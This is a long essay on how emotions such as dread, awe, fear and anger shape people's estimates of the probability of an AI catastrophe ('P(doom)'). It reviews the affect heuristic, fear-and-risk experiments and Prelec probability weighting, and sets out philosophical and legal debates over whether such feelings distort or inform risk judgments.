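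An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose differences between hazards contribute a variance of 1 to people's ratings, personal opinions add a variance of 4, and the factors capture the differences between hazards perfectly. The factors then explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people reduces the variance from personal opinions to 4/100, so the same factors explain 1/1.04, or 96%, of the variation in the averaged ratings.

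Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, provide the largest set of averages. They collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, and found that the nine scales explained 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk. This fits Sjöberg's account, since the figure concerns averages. Sjöberg also argued that the standard list of qualities was incomplete because it omitted, for instance, whether people see a technology as tampering with nature. The new data support this too, since the share explained rose to 91.0% when Hussain and colleagues added information about which words people associate with each hazard. A single component closely related to dread accounted for most of the explained variation in their data, while the unknown factor no longer stood out clearly.

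Sjöberg's objection matters a great deal for P(doom). The psychometric method explains why people on average find nuclear power riskier than bicycles. But people who disagree about P(doom) are judging the same hazard, and the method could fully explain differences in average ratings between hazards without explaining why one person says 2% and another says 50%.

### One feeling behind two judgments

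The affect heuristic is a theory of how an individual's feelings about a technology shape their judgments of its risks and benefits. Psychologists proposed it to explain why people in many surveys rate the technologies they find most beneficial as the least risky. In reality, risk and benefit should be unrelated or rise together, because society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that the inverse relation in people's ratings depended on how they felt about a technology overall. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

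In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) turned this into a step-by-step account. People's mental images of a technology carry good and bad feelings, which together form what the paper calls an "affective pool". When asked how risky the technology is, people consult that pool instead of working through the evidence, which is quicker and easier. If the overall feeling is good, they judge the risk to be low. They judge benefit by the same feeling, so anything that changes it should move the two judgments in opposite directions.

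A rival explanation, which doesn't involve feelings, is that people may read "How risky is it?" as "How bad is it on balance?" and deliberately subtract the benefits before answering. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feelings were involved.

In the first study, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Half could take as long as they liked. The others watched a clock run down and had 5.2 seconds for each rating. Hurried people have less chance to reason, so if feelings link the two judgments, the inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings should be stronger among them. The relation was stronger in the hurried group, but the size of the difference depends on how one calculates it.

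| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Across items, using group averages | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across items, within each person (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, within each item (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The evidence for an effect of hurry within each person is weak. The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 only just approaches significance on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.1. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students averaged 4.4 seconds per risk rating and the others 5.5.

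The last row of the table is the closest to the question about P(doom) because it compares different people's views of the same technology. Hurried students who thought a technology was more beneficial tended to think it less risky. Among unhurried students this tendency almost disappeared, and for nuclear power the correlation was −0.07. Someone who has thought about AI for years before giving a P(doom) is more like the unhurried students. But there were only 26 unhurried students, so the estimate for any one technology is very imprecise.

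The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgment of a technology's risk would change their judgment of its benefit, and vice versa. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated all three again. Each group's texts argued that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. Each text was meant to discuss only risks or only benefits. For example, students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't discuss benefits.

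Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating that the text addressed had a correlation of −0.75 with changes in the other rating. Individuals' ratings were much less predictable. The text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved opposite to the prediction in 23%.

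### Does the effect hold up?

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. The correlation across the twelve combinations was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. These correlations show a consistent pattern in twelve averages, but they don't measure how far a person's judgment moved. The changes in the ratings that the texts didn't address are more informative.

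| What people read | What they judged | Predicted change | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but reading that a technology had little benefit did not make people think it riskier. This prediction had also failed for nuclear power and food preservatives in the original study. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning of low benefit may evoke little feeling, or that people may know useless technologies are rarely allowed to be dangerous.

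The experimenters assigned the texts at random, so the difference between groups is the fairest measure of the effect. The change in judged risk was 0.48 points lower among people who read that the benefits were high than among people who read that they were low. By the same measure, information about risk changed judged benefit by 1.75 points. If AI's accomplishments lower anyone's estimate of its dangers through the affect heuristic, they do so through the first, weaker effect.

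The inverse relation might depend on how researchers ask for the ratings, since people who rate risk and benefit together might contrast the two. To test this, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had some young Swedish adults rate only the risks of 64 activities, others only the benefits, and others both. After exclusions, 575 people remained. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people did. Among people who rated both, the within-person correlation averaged −0.50. Skagerlund and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people's risk and benefit ratings remained moderately stable over two years.

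Some of that correlation probably reflects real differences between the activities. They ranged from reading and drinking water to smoking and taking cocaine, and a person with no feelings about any of them would still rate cocaine as more dangerous and less beneficial than water. Fox-Glassman and Weber used a list with fewer such extremes, and told people judging benefits to ignore the risks and people judging risks to ignore the benefits. The inverse relation disappeared, and average benefit explained only 0.5% of the variation in average risk. They report that the 1978 study had found no significant relation either, although Finucane and colleagues cite that study as an example of an inverse relation.

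These results can still be explained without feelings. If people usually subtract benefits from risks when they hear the word "risky", a text about high benefits will lower their risk rating even if it doesn't change their feelings. Efendic and colleagues note that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Neither their study nor the original experiment tested whether the texts changed risk ratings by changing feelings.

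Differences between people provide better evidence that the heuristic involves intuition. In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students three problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people think of ten. Students who solved more of these problems showed a weaker inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit (a correlation of 0.44, or 0.32 after allowing for general intelligence). The result needs repeating with more students, but it suggests that people who are good at checking their first reaction rely on the heuristic less. The same might be true of people who forecast AI risk carefully.

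No participant in any of these experiments gave a probability. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* includes probability judgments among those that feelings may guide, but a question about P(doom) differs from a question about riskiness in ways that could weaken the effect. People can answer "How risky is AI?" by weighing its dangers against its benefits. "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" doesn't call for that weighing, because extinction would count the same whatever good AI had done first. The inverse relation should therefore shrink when people give probabilities if it comes mainly from that weighing, but persist if it comes from feelings.

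### Why mixed feelings are a hard case

The theory works best for people who mostly like or mostly dislike a technology. A person who feels awe and fear at AI has strong positive and negative feelings in the affective pool, and Finucane and colleagues don't specify how people combine them. They mention theorists who suppose that people use a rapid "affective algebra", whose rules nobody has discovered.

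The simplest rule is subtraction. In a net-feeling model, the good and bad feelings cancel, and only the difference affects judged risk:

risk = c − k · (awe − fear).

Here c is the risk a person would judge with no net feeling either way, and k is the strength of the heuristic. In a two-channel model, each feeling has an effect of its own:

risk = c − p · awe + q · fear.

Both formulas treat awe as pleasant. But threat-based awe may sometimes involve no pleasure, as Keltner thinks is true of "dark awe." In that case, p could be zero or even negative.

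Suppose two people rate their awe and fear of AI from 1 ("not at all") to 7. Person A rates both at 6, and Person B rates both at 1. The table shows how much risk each would judge AI to pose, on a seven-point scale, if c is 3 and the other numbers take invented values.

| Model | Person A (awe 6, fear 6) | Person B (awe 1, fear 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Net feeling, any k | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two channels, fear stronger (p = 0.2, q = 0.5) | 4.8 | 3.3 |
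| Two channels, awe stronger (p = 0.5, q = 0.2) | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Two channels, equal strength (p = q = 0.3) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Under the net-feeling model, being torn between strong awe and strong fear of AI has the same effect on judged risk as being indifferent. Under a two-channel model, a torn person may judge the risk much higher or lower than an indifferent person, depending on which feeling has more influence. The models agree about these two people only when awe and fear have equal influence. Experiments on people who simply like or dislike a technology can't distinguish the models, because those people don't have mixed feelings.

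A third possibility is that people consult whichever feeling comes to mind first. Person A's judgments might then vary from day to day but average out to match Person B's, which would seem to support the net-feeling model.

### What data would decide between the models

Researchers could test this by measuring awe, fear and P(doom) in a large group and estimating p and q separately. If q − p reliably differs from zero, simple subtraction is wrong. The group would need to include many people like Person A and many like Person B, because those are the people for whom the models' predictions differ.

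However, this test works only if a 6 for awe is as strong a feeling as a 6 for fear, and nobody knows whether it is. If one point of fear is as strong as two points of awe, people could be subtracting one feeling from the other, as in the net-feeling model, and q would still be twice as large as p. If the units can be chosen freely, the net-feeling model fits a single judgment as well as the two-channel model does.

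Researchers can solve this problem by also asking how much AI will benefit humanity. If a single net feeling drives both judgments, a point of fear must offset the same number of points of awe in each. But suppose a point of fear raises judged risk by 0.5 and a point of awe lowers it by only 0.1, while a point of awe raises judged benefit by 0.5 and a point of fear lowers it by only 0.1. A point of fear then offsets five points of awe in the risk judgment but only a fifth of a point in the benefit judgment. A single net feeling could not produce both patterns, whatever the units.

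The closest data on AI measure beliefs rather than feelings. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) asked 291 people three questions about how risky AI was and three about its value to society. Factor analysis separated the answers into two factors that correlated at −0.31. Correcting for measurement error in such short questionnaires strengthens the correlation only to about −0.39. If a single net feeling determined both judgments, the corrected correlation would be close to −1, so something else must also matter. That could be a second feeling or what people know about AI.

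A randomized experiment could establish whether the feelings caused the estimates, which even a survey with all the right questions couldn't do. It would need all four combinations of high and low awe with high and low fear. Everyone could watch a demonstration of the same AI system, with images and narration that emphasized its grandeur, its menace, both or neither. The experimenters would check that each version evoked the intended feelings and that viewers of all four had learned the same things.

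They would then compare the average P(doom) of the group that felt both emotions with that of the group that felt neither. A reliable difference would count against the simplest net-feeling model, and a separate question about benefit would test the versions with other units. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the experiment would need about 565 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. That is ten times as many people as Finucane and colleagues had in their whole time-pressure experiment. A smaller study could easily miss the difference, making it look as if awe and fear cancel out.

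## How fear acts on judged likelihood and on the weight of small chances

Participants in the affect heuristic experiments rated how risky a technology was. Psychologists who study fear have more often asked how likely something is, so their results bear more directly on P(doom). Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% when calm might say 5% when afraid. Or they might still say 1% but be willing to give up far more to prevent it, because fear has raised only the decision weight they give that 1%.

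### Fear, anger and pessimism

Early research on emotion and risk mostly compared good feelings with bad ones. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes a typical result, in which people who had read a sad newspaper article gave higher risk estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who had read a happy one. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought it also mattered which bad feeling a person had. Their appraisal-tendency framework is about how people appraise, or read, their situation. People tend to feel afraid when they don't know what will happen and can't control it, and angry when they are sure what has happened and think they can do something about it.

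Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these appraisals over to unrelated judgments. A frightened person should be pessimistic about the future and an angry person optimistic, although both emotions are unpleasant. They reported this pattern in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In the largest of the four studies, 601 students estimated their chances of events such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful students were more pessimistic, while angry students' answers resembled those of happy ones. In another study, Lerner and Keltner evoked fear or anger and found the same contrast, which suggests that the emotions caused the difference.

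After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Evoking fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and evoking anger did the opposite. The same pattern held among people who were already afraid or angry. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

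The estimates were very high overall. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reports that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. If 20% had been right, more than 50 million people would have been affected. The two figures are also inconsistent, because in a representative sample people's own risks should average close to the average American's risk. Fear need not explain these errors, since some people may have used "20%" loosely to mean "unlikely", so the effect of the emotions can be judged only from the difference between the randomly assigned groups.

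Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) found in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* that their sample's judgments of terror risks, but not of routine risks such as violent crime, were related to whether people lived within 100 miles of the site. People near New York may have been more afraid, but they also had some reason to expect another attack nearby, so it is hard to tell how much fear affected their judgments. The same problem arises with AI researchers, who may be frightened by what they know.

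### How large is the effect, and does it hold up?

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. More fearful people took fewer risks or gave higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. The simple average was 0.17 for the 43 results on judged likelihood and 0.15 for the 52 results from experiments that evoked fear. The relationship was stronger in people with clinical anxiety (0.33).

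In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.15 means that the groups' averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. If people's answers about P(doom) had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the effect carried over to AI, making people afraid would raise their average answer by about nine points. This is a guess based on research on other topics, in which correlations ranged from −0.52, where fear went with taking more risks, to 0.84. The correlations varied less for judged likelihood (standard deviation 0.12) than for choices (0.27).

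Two findings do not fit simple accounts of fear. Effects were not reliably larger in studies where groups differed more in fear, so there is little reason to assume that the most frightened forecaster has the most distorted estimate. The average effect was also smaller when researchers compared frightened people with angry people (0.13) than with calm people (0.25), though the difference could be due to chance. If anger makes people optimistic, the comparison with angry people should have shown the larger effect.

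Wake and colleagues included only incidental fear. They left out studies that asked how much people feared a particular thing, such as cancer or terrorism, but did not measure whether those people felt afraid at the time or were generally anxious. Most fear of AI is integral, so it could affect P(doom) more than their averages suggest, and some of that effect might be warranted.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies. The original results were worth checking because some of the p-values were 0.055 and 0.08, which are significant only on a one-sided test. The 780 American participants answered questions about their temperament, then rated how likely they were to experience 23 events compared with similar people. Fearful people were again more pessimistic. After controlling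 for fear and happiness, angry people were more optimistic about good events, such as doubling their income, but more pessimistic about bad ones, such as developing cancer.

An AI catastrophe is a bad event, so this result suggests that angry people would give a higher P(doom), contrary to the original theory. Optimism about bad events correlated at −0.36 with fear and −0.28 with anger. However, Lu and colleagues did not repeat the study that evoked emotions, so these correlations apply to people who are generally anxious or irritable and don't show how temporary fear or anger changes someone's estimates.

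Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which, like fear, concerns something uncertain that a person doesn't fully control. Hopeful people were optimistic about ambiguous events, although the theory implies that this similarity to fear should make them pessimistic. Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to make people expect the worst. If the same is true of awe, someone who enjoys being bewildered by AI might not have a higher P(doom), while threat-based awe, which includes a feeling of powerlessness, might act more like fear.

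### When the stated probability stays the same

A person can be terrified on an airplane while knowing that a crash is extremely unlikely. Loewenstein and colleagues explain such cases with their risk-as-feelings hypothesis. It holds that people assess the probability and severity of an outcome but also react to it emotionally, with fear or dread felt now rather than the regret or disappointment they expect to feel later. When the assessment and the emotion diverge, people often act on the emotion.

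Fear diverges from judged probability because it depends heavily on mental images, and the picture of a disaster looks much the same whether its chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. In several experiments, people learned how likely they were to get an electric shock, then waited through a countdown. Their heart rate and sweating increased with the strength of the shock they expected, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero. In another study, people said how much they would pay for risky investments and how much they would worry about them. The probabilities affected the prices much more than the worry.

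Vivid images can make people's choices inconsistent. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism. Feelings also seem to matter more when people choose for themselves. In another experiment, anxious people made more cautious choices than others did for themselves, but anxiety didn't predict caution when they chose for someone else.

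Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether people give less weight to probability when an outcome stirs their emotions. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the price of avoiding the $20 loss rose from $1 to $18, but the price of avoiding the shock rose only from $7 to $10. Students' valuations of a prize also depended less on probability when it was a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome than when it was a $500 tuition discount.

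### Prelec's weighting function

Economists describe this insensitivity with a curve that converts the probability p of an outcome into its decision weight w(p). The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a widely used version in 1998:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a).

If a is 1, the weight equals the probability. As a falls toward 0, the curve gets flatter, so differences in probability matter less. For a probability of 1%, −ln p is 4.605. With a = 0.65, raising 4.605 to the power 0.65 gives 2.70, and the weight is exp(−2.70), or about 0.07. With a = 0.4, the weight is about 0.16, so a person with this value gives a 1% chance about sixteen times the weight it would have if a were 1.

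| Stated probability | Weight if a = 1 | Weight if a = 0.65 | Weight if a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

These values of a are illustrative and don't come from measurements of how people respond to AI. If a is 0.4, two people whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ a hundredfold, at 0.01% and 1%, give it weights that differ less than twofold. They might therefore make similar choices even if they disagree strongly about P(doom).

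All versions of the curve cross at a probability of about 37%. Above that point, lowering a reduces the weight. If fear works by lowering a, it should make catastrophe count for more among people who think it unlikely, and for slightly less among people who think it likely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the extreme case "probability neglect." He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give little or no thought to how likely it is. In Prelec's formula, as the parameter a approaches 0, the weight approaches 0.37 for every probability except 0% and 100%. A person who weighted probabilities this way would work as hard to prevent a catastrophe with a one in a million chance as to prevent the same catastrophe if it were nearly certain.

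The prices in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment suggest that people can come close to this. If what people pay is proportional to the decision weight, the prices fit a value of a around 0.70 for the $20 loss and around 0.06 for the shock.

### The dispute over emotional outcomes

The low value of *a* may be partly due to how Rottenstreich and Hsee asked the question. A person can easily work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, but a shock has no price to multiply by 1%. Participants who couldn't put a price on a shock may have given similar, vague answers whatever the odds. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the coupon and the tuition discount, since both were worth $500.

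Makani et al. (2024) describe a later experiment in which Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid side effects of medication, such as memory loss or diarrhea. The researchers then used each student's prices to construct choices between medications and equivalent choices about money. Makani et al. cite the experiment as one of several laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions when the outcomes were emotional.

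These side effects were hypothetical. In *A shocking experiment*, people chose between gambles on real electric shocks, and their estimated probability weighting was similar to what others had found for losses of money. So a painful outcome doesn't always flatten the weighting curve. An AI catastrophe is closer to the hypothetical side effects, because people can only imagine it.

Fear unrelated to the decision at hand may have little effect on decision weights. In one problem, Lu and colleagues asked participants to choose between a pandemic program that would save some people for certain and one that might save everyone or no one. The problem gave the odds, so fear could affect the choice only by changing how much weight participants gave the outcomes or their chances. Fearful participants were no more likely than others to avoid the gamble (a correlation of −0.03). Matsumoto and Wilson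 (2022) evoked fear, anger and other emotions in 307 students and found that those in a neutral state were the least inclined to take risks. Neither study used a rare catastrophe, for which overweighting should be greatest.

### Why support for strict rules doesn't reveal an inflated probability

Support for strong AI regulation is unreliable evidence that fear has inflated someone's P(doom), as research on terrorism suggests. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry about the September 11 attacks generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid, but supported tougher policies. Inferring the two groups' risk estimates from their policy preferences would have put the groups in the wrong order.

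Decision weights can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose fear lowers a in Prelec's formula from 0.65 to 0.4 for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. They will then act like a calmer person who puts it at almost 8%. An observer who sees only their choices may conclude that they have exaggerated the probability eightfold, though their estimate hasn't changed.

A person may also want a strict rule because it promises to remove a danger completely. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of insect spray poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, even though the second cut would prevent twice as many poisonings. Someone with the same preference might favor a ban on advanced AI over safety standards that would prevent more expected harm across a wider range of systems.

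To separate these explanations, researchers could evoke fear in half of a group and then ask everyone for their P(doom). They could also ask everyone to suppose that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 1%, and ask how long they would delay AI's benefits to eliminate that risk. If the frightened half gave the same P(doom) but accepted a longer delay, fear would have changed how much weight people gave the danger. The researchers would also need to check whether frightened people accepted the 1% figure, because the second answer would be hard to interpret if they didn't.

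### When a catastrophe feels too small

Insurance against rare disasters is not easy to sell, which suggests that people do not always give small chances too much weight. With a = 0.65, a person who valued money in proportion to its amount should be willing to pay about seven times the expected loss to insure against a 1% risk. But Mankaï, Marchand and Le (2023), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks*, combined 38 studies and found that people offered only 87% of the expected loss on average. They note that people tend to ignore a risk when its probability is below the level that concerns them. People offered more, relative to the expected loss, when researchers told them the probability.

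These studies covered damage to property and excluded risks to life, so they don't show that people would undervalue protection from extinction. But Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people buy too little insurance against hazards they can't picture vividly, and this explanation could apply to AI. Flood insurance is hard to sell even with large subsidies. People who have been in a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it, even after allowing for how likely they think a flood is. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so someone might sincerely put its chance at 5% but not act because they feel no fear.

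A vivid picture can also frighten people into avoiding the subject. In the 1960s, psychologists showed films about smoking and lung cancer to visitors at a state fair. The most frightening films made people less willing to have an X-ray, although they also led to less smoking. In an earlier study, a very frightening message about dental hygiene made people avoid further information on the subject. Someone too frightened to read about AI might likewise keep their existing P(doom) even if new evidence should change it. Gowers's reluctance to think about extinction shows that even people who are used to following arguments can avoid a frightening subject.

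Feelings also respond poorly to the size of a disaster. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing by calculation from valuing by feeling. Someone who calculates will consider saving four animals much better than saving one, but someone who goes by feeling responds to the image of an animal in trouble, which is about as moving in either case. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the research on dread, uses the term psychic numbing for how feelings fail to keep up as the number of victims grows.

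Numbing can outweigh the extra weight people give to small chances. Suppose, for illustration, that how bad a disaster feels increases with the square root of the number of deaths. Eight billion deaths is a thousand times as many as eight million, but will feel only about 32 times as bad. A 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, ten times as many as a disaster that is certain to kill eight million. But with a = 0.65, the 1% chance has a weight of 0.07, so it will feel only about twice as bad as the certain disaster. With a = 0.4, it will feel five times as bad, which is still only half the tenfold difference in expected deaths. A person could therefore give the chance of extinction sixteen times too much weight and still do too little about it, while their P(doom) stays at 1%.

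## When feelings make a judgment better

Experiments have shown that fear can change how likely people think a danger is, but not that the change is always a mistake. Anyone who claims that awe and dread distort P(doom) must also assume that the evidence doesn't justify the change. Some philosophers and legal scholars would reject that assumption because they think people use emotions to notice things that matter.

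### When fear and awe fit their object

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object is the way the emotion makes it seem. Fear of a bear is fitting if the bear is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), separate an emotion's "shape" from its "size". Someone afraid of a wasp may feel the right emotion but far too much of it.

Fear of AI can be fitting even if P(doom) is only 1%, since a 1% chance that everyone dies is a serious danger. So a person's fear, even when they have good reason for it, doesn't show whether their estimate is right or too high.

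Awe is fitting only if the thing really exceeds the person's understanding. An AI model's proof of a famous theorem might warrant awe in someone who last followed AI in 2015. That person has good reason to distrust any P(doom) based on their old idea of what machines can do, but awe alone gives them no reason to raise it rather than lower it.

Awe and fear can be fitting at the same time. In *Ambivalence for Cognitivists*, Wringe considers Patricia, who loses a promotion to a friendly rival and is disappointed but also happy for him. If emotions are judgments, she may seem to contradict herself. Wringe borrows an answer from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who thought that each emotion involves one judgment about the world and another about how to respond. Patricia can correctly judge that her loss is bad and that her rival's success is good. The tension is between her judgments about how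 to respond, because she feels that she should both shrink from the news and welcome it.

Someone with mixed feelings about AI may be right both that its abilities are magnificent and that it might kill people. They are torn over whether to welcome AI or resist it.

### What a calculation leaves out

The philosopher Sabine Roeser has long argued against the view that emotions about risk are irrational. Policymakers often assess a technology by adding up its expected costs and benefits. Psyche's *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates* argues that this method tends to overlook fairness and autonomy, and that emotions can draw attention to them. A person who is angry that a few companies are risking everyone's lives has noticed that the public hasn't consented to the risk, which P(doom) doesn't measure.

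But consent affects whether a risk is acceptable, not how likely the disaster is. Suppose a company exposes volunteers to a 5% chance of death, then exposes other people to the same chance without asking them. The second act should make people angrier at the company, but the probability is still 5%. Anyone who raises their estimate because they are angrier is treating a sound moral judgment as evidence of likelihood. Roeser's argument therefore gives people a reason to consult their feelings when deciding what to do, but not when estimating P(doom).

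Fear might also reflect how easily a disaster could happen, as distinct from how probable it is. In *Emotions in the Evaluation of Legal Risk*, Ware contrasts the usual probabilistic account of risk with a modal one, in which a risk is greater if less would have to change for the bad event to happen. For example, two bombs might each have a one in a million chance of exploding, one if a computer draws a particular number and the other only if a dozen unrelated safeguards fail on the same day. The first may seem more alarming because a single draw could set it off. Someone who reacts this way isn't necessarily confused, but they would be wrong to think the first bomb more likely to explode.

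Fear is sometimes evidence of how likely a harm is. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts' intuitions can be trusted when a situation offers reliable cues and the experts have had enough feedback to learn them. An engineer who has watched hundreds of AI agents misbehave may be uneasy about one before being able to explain why. Colleagues would be wise to look into that unease, but nobody has had the same kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

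### Kahan's defense of emotion and Sunstein's reply

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) that people use emotion to work out which attitude toward a danger expresses their values. For example, people who dislike inequality tend to worry about the risks of industry, while people who prize free markets tend to dismiss them. Psychologists who study the affect heuristic instead treat emotion as a shortcut.

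If emotion is a shortcut, people should rely on it less as they learn more about a technology, but if Kahan is right, they should rely on it more. This is because they need to know something about a technology before they can tell what it means for their values. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested this with nanotechnology. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet almost 90% had a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings had more influence, relative to other factors, among people who knew more.

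If the same is true of AI, expertise may not make a person's P(doom) any less dependent on feelings. This dependence isn't necessarily a fault, since well-informed people's feelings may reflect what they have learned.

Kahan's theory defends people's emotions better than it defends their factual estimates. After a school shooting, he writes, egalitarians focus on the dead children and worry more about gun ownership, while individualists focus on the staff who weren't allowed to carry guns and worry more about gun control. Both reactions may express the person's values, but the effect of gun control on deaths doesn't depend on anyone's values. Kahan also suggests that people may report beliefs that express their values without truly forming those beliefs. Someone who states a P(doom) of 90% or 0.01% might likewise be partly declaring loyalty.

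Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's view of risk as a product of limited rationality. Cass Sunstein, their opponent in this debate, objects that an emotion can respond to a real danger and still be out of proportion to its probability. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) cites as evidence an experiment on arsenic in drinking water. People were willing to pay more to remove a cancer risk when it was ten times larger, but far less than ten times as much. Fear of cancer is fitting at either level of risk, but someone who fears both about equally can't use that fear to tell which level they face.

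Sunstein's reply works less well as an argument that frightened people overestimate AI risk. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) warn of "harmful overreactions to risks" because most terrible events are very unlikely. But people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The reply shows that people shouldn't base their estimate of P(doom) on how afraid they are, but a frightened person's estimate could still be too low.

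### Tracing a feeling to its source

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people treat their feelings as information. When people judge something complicated, they often ask themselves how they feel about it. This can work well if the thing itself caused the feeling, but a feeling caused by something else will mislead them.

In the best-known test, which Schwarz and Clore published in 1983, an interviewer telephoned fewer than a hundred people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, but the difference nearly disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, as if making small talk. The question gave people an explanation for their low mood without improving it, so they stopped treating the mood as evidence of how their lives were going.

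Asking about the weather changed answers on rainy days much more than on sunny ones. Schwarz and Clore thought that people look for explanations for bad moods more than they do for good ones. If so, someone asked to estimate P(doom) might discount their fear because they had slept badly, but never ask whether a good mood had made them too hopeful.

Later studies have cast doubt on the effect of weather. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found either no relationship or a very small one. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine experiments in which mood affected life satisfaction less, and less consistently, than the original work suggested. Lucas and Lawless didn't test whether drawing attention to the weather removes its influence, but if weather hardly affects the answers, there is little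 influence to remove.

Forecasters could still easily use the method by noting what else might be affecting their mood before they give a P(doom). At best, this would reduce the influence of feelings unrelated to AI. It wouldn't help someone who is too frightened by AI itself, because they would correctly trace their fear to AI and then give it full weight.

### Do mixed feelings make people more accurate?

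Laura Rees, Naomi Rothman and colleagues reported in *The Ambivalent Mind Can Be a Wise Mind* (2013) that people who felt happy and sad at the same time made more accurate estimates than people with simpler feelings. They attributed this to greater openness to other points of view.

Simple arithmetic shows why such openness could help. Suppose two people estimate a city's temperature, and each is typically wrong by 10 degrees. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only about 7 degrees, because some of the errors cancel. If the errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

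10 · √((1 + r)/2).

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.5 degrees, so averaging hardly helps. People who estimate P(doom) often read the same essays and follow the same arguments, so their errors are likely to be related. Being open to one another's views may therefore not improve their estimates much.

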